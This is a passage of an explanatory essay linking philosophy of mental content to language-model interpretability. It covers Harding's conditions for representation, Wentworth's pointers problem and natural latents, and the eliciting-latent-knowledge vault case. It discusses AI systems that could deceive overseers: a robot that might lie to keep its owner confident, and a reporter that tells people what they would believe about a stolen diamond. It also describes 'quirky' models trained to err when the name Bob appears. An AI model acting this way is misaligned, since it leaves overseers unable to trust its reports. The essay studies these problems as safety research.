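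The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a leading defender of interpretationism, gave interpretation a larger role. In one of his examples, a drinks machine built to accept American quarters is shipped to Panama, where a local coin triggers the same internal state. In the United States, that state would count as detecting a quarter, and accepting the Panamanian coin would be a mistake. In Panama, where the owner wants the machine to take the local coin, the state comes to count as detecting that coin, even though the mechanism has not changed. Dennett thought that no deeper fact settles what the state means during the changeover, and that the same is true of people's thoughts.

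Both views raise the question of whose interpretation counts. Egan holds that it is the scientist's, so a state's content can change with the question the scientist is asking. Dennett accepts any interpretation that predicts well enough, and if two predict equally well, neither is the only correct one. A being that could predict the host's every movement from physics would not need to attribute beliefs to the host. Dennett answered that it would miss a real pattern, because many different arrangements of particles would all lead the host to bet on an apple.

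If the host's thought is about the sock only because a scientist interprets it that way, the scientist's thought about the host seems to need another interpreter, since that thought has content too. One could accept this and deny that there has to be a first interpreter. A banknote has value because people accept it from one another, and nobody's acceptance had to come first. It is much less clear whether content can work this way, because accepting a banknote already requires thoughts about banknotes.

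In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) argues that content is sometimes more than a gloss. In Egan's view, a scientist who says that a group of neurons represents faces could equally have said "two dots above a curved line", because both correlate with the same activity. Heemskerk uses a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao to reply that the choice is limited by what the system itself can tell apart and decode, rather than by the scientist's purposes.

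Heemskerk accepts Egan's condition that content explains something only if a change in content would change the system. In the suitcase example, nothing changes in the sleeping host when the sister swaps the suitcases overnight. If the swap alone changes what the host's thoughts are about, their content has changed without any change in the host, which fails the condition. So even if Heemskerk is right that the content "apple" or "face" can help explain behaviour, it does not follow that reference to one particular apple does.

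### When a network represents something

Researchers who say that a network represents a hidden object need some standard for the claim. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
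- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding measures information with the formula

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the property and h the activations. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. Suppose half the suitcases in a set of stories hold a sock and half an apple, so that the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If a probe always gives one answer a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time, its average error, measured in bits, is 0.47. The remaining uncertainty can't be greater than that, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about the contents.

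To test whether a system uses information about a property, researchers change its activations so that they carry less of that information, then check whether the system does worse at its task. The change has to leave other information intact, which is difficult because the same activations usually carry information about many properties. Because it is also unclear how the rest of the network uses the activations, Harding requires the change to make the predictions of every plausible probe less certain, not only those of the probe the researcher trained.

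The condition on misrepresentation is meant to explain failures. If a model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", a researcher might suggest that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the error only if some state caused the rest of the network to process the noun as a verb.

The table applies Harding's conditions to four earlier results.

| Network and property | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
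|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2: a ball is in the closed box | Yes, in the encoder | Hardly any | Not shown |
| OLMo-2-1B: the belief state | Yes | Not where Dai and colleagues tested it | Not shown |
| Ehrlich and colleagues' transformer: the belief about one process | Yes | Yes, in most cases | Yes, since a belief from another sequence produced the predictions that fit it |
| CodeLlama-13B: an object has left its box | Yes | Yes | Plausibly, when two boxes each hold a pill |

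The tag in the last row is wrong about the second pill only if the property concerns the object and not its name, which Harding's conditions leave open. The conditions apply once a researcher has chosen a property and a task, and Harding says she fixes the task in advance to avoid the question of how a model's states could have meaning independently of human interpretation. Her conditions are therefore a good test of whether a network carries and uses information, but they don't determine what that information is about, and she does not present them as a full definition.

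Other papers have changed the list of conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a representation tied to one task explains too little, and drops the condition on misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds that condition redundant for its purposes, but requires a model's beliefs to be coherent and its representation of truth to be uniform across subjects.

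Dropping misrepresentation is a problem if the goal is to find errors. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and a philosopher called Steve discuss a person who sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. The cow activates the internal state that horses normally cause, so a method based only on correlations would assign that state the meaning "horse, or cow at night", under which the person made no mistake. Wentworth and Steve suggest looking at what training selected the state for, as teleosemantics does.

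One reader preferred to look at the predictions. If the person confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, they were wrong. This test fits Byrnes's approach well because it needs only predictions and observations. It works for a suitcase that somebody opens, and for an unopened one if the host can say what opening it would reveal. It is harder to apply to a language model, which predicts words. A model that continues a flat-earther's essay with "the earth is flat" may have predicted the text perfectly, even though the claim is false.

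### Caring about things in one's own model

Unclear cases of reference have done little practical harm so far, but they matter more once a machine has to act on what someone wants. Wentworth describes the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables in their models of the world, and they care about the actual values of those variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to actually be happy, and not just want to believe it.

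Suppose the host asks a household robot to keep the guest's lucky sock safe. A robot that maximised the host's confidence in the sock's safety could lie. To do what the host wants, the robot has to find the thing in the world, or in its own model, that matches the host's variable for the sock. Wentworth's problem is to say which thing that is and what "matches" means. He points out that there may be no such thing. A person can care about the happiness of ghosts, but a robot with a better model of the world would have no variable for ghosts, and it would predict badly if it used the person's model instead.

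After the sister's swap, the host might ask the robot to post "the thing in the suitcase" to the guest. Byrnes's advice to describe the situation in more words gives the robot a full account of both suitcases, but it still has to choose whether to send the sock or the apple. The robot could ask the host, who would presumably want the guest to have the sock, so the need to choose does not show that there is a hidden fact about what the words referred to.

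Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, made a similar suggestion about ghosts. He argued in a comment that researchers should not impose a general rule for matching one model to another. People often discover that something they care about does not exist, and they have ways of dealing with it. In his view, a machine should learn the ways that people would endorse on reflection. This also answers whose interpretation counts, since a machine acting on someone's behalf would use that person's.

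There has been mathematical progress on matching one model's variables to another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two models that make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may use different latent variables. They ask when one model's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's, so that anyone who knows the second can work out the first. The guarantee holds if the first variable meets two conditions:

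- **Mediation.** The variable accounts for any connection between the two sets of observations.
- **Redundancy.** Each set is enough on its own to work out the variable.

Suppose a suitcase holds either a sock or an apple, and the host tilts it twenty times in the morning and twenty times in the evening. As before, an apple thuds nine times out of ten and a sock one time out of ten. The contents explain the connection between the morning's thuds and the evening's, and either set of twenty tilts almost always reveals the contents. If any other model makes the same predictions and explains the connection with its own variable, that variable must reflect whatever the morning and evening have in common, including whether the suitcase holds an apple. The variable is therefore almost always enough to work out the contents, whatever it is called. This guarantee would fail with only one tilt in the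 morning and one in the evening, because a single thud still leaves an 18% chance of a sock.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions would suffice. The other model could use either the morning's record or the evening's as its latent variable, so the contents must be recoverable from each record alone.

This answers part of the pointers problem, and it limits how different two good models can be. But it only matches variables in one model with variables in the other. The theorem still holds if the other model has a variable for the suitcase's tendency to thud and none for fruit. It also assumes that both models predict equally well, which isn't true of a person who believes in ghosts and a machine that doesn't.

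### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which a mistake about a hidden object would have serious consequences. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It considers many plans, and a model predicts what the camera would show after each one. People choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. In some plans, a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera, so the predicted video looks perfect.

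To predict the video correctly, the model may need to represent the theft. If the screen later tears, for example, the camera will show an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

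- The direct translator finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and reports what they imply.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and reports that.

They give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters. If the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator will fit the labels better.

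Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator. Penalising complexity might work, because the human simulator has to contain a model of how a person reasons. But if the predictor represents the world atom by atom, translating from atoms to diamonds could be more complicated than simulating a person. They found a possible counterexample to each of the main penalties they considered, though they thought some approaches still deserved more work.

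"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" handles definitions much as Byrnes does. It says that the predictor "knows" about the theft but doesn't formally define knowledge, and it leaves the final judgement to people. It sets aside borderline cases, such as whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has replaced it piece by piece, because every method it examines already fails in cases where the answer is clear.

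"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" lists informal signs that a model knows the answer to a question, and these amount to a rough theory of content. The question must be about something in the world. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably correlate with that thing, and that correlation must be part of why the model predicts well. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for aboutness are much the same. The vault example therefore supports a position between Byrnes's and cubefox's. Researchers can make progress without necessary and sufficient conditions for aboutness, but they need a way to tell a variable for the diamond from a variable for what people will believe about it. An explanation of the predictor's behaviour that omits this distinction could be complete, and the vault's owner still wouldn't know which variable to read.

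*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which Burns and colleagues found, without using labels, directions in a language model's activations that correlate with whether statements are true. This weakens the objection that probes only return what researchers put in, but it does not remove the difficulty with the vault, because a consistent record of what people believe could have much the same structure as a record of the truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes for truth generalise reasonably well from a small amount of labelled data.

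The experiment closest to the vault case used "quirky" language models, which Mallen and Belrose trained to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that simple probes could recover the correct answer from the activations even when the model's output was wrong, so the models still held that answer. But they had also been trained to answer similar questions correctly when Bob was not mentioned. Nobody can train a model this way on thefts that no person would detect, because there would be no correct labels.

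The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, sets the goal of separating predictions in which the diamond "actually" stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. Mechanistic anomaly detection would check whether the model predicts a picture of a diamond for the usual reason. In ordinary cases, the diamond's presence explains the picture. If something else explains it this time, the owner should be suspicious, even if nobody can say what the unusual activations represent. The owner could then reject the plan without translating every variable in the model, but someone would still have to choose the ordinary cases and be right that the diamond was present in them.
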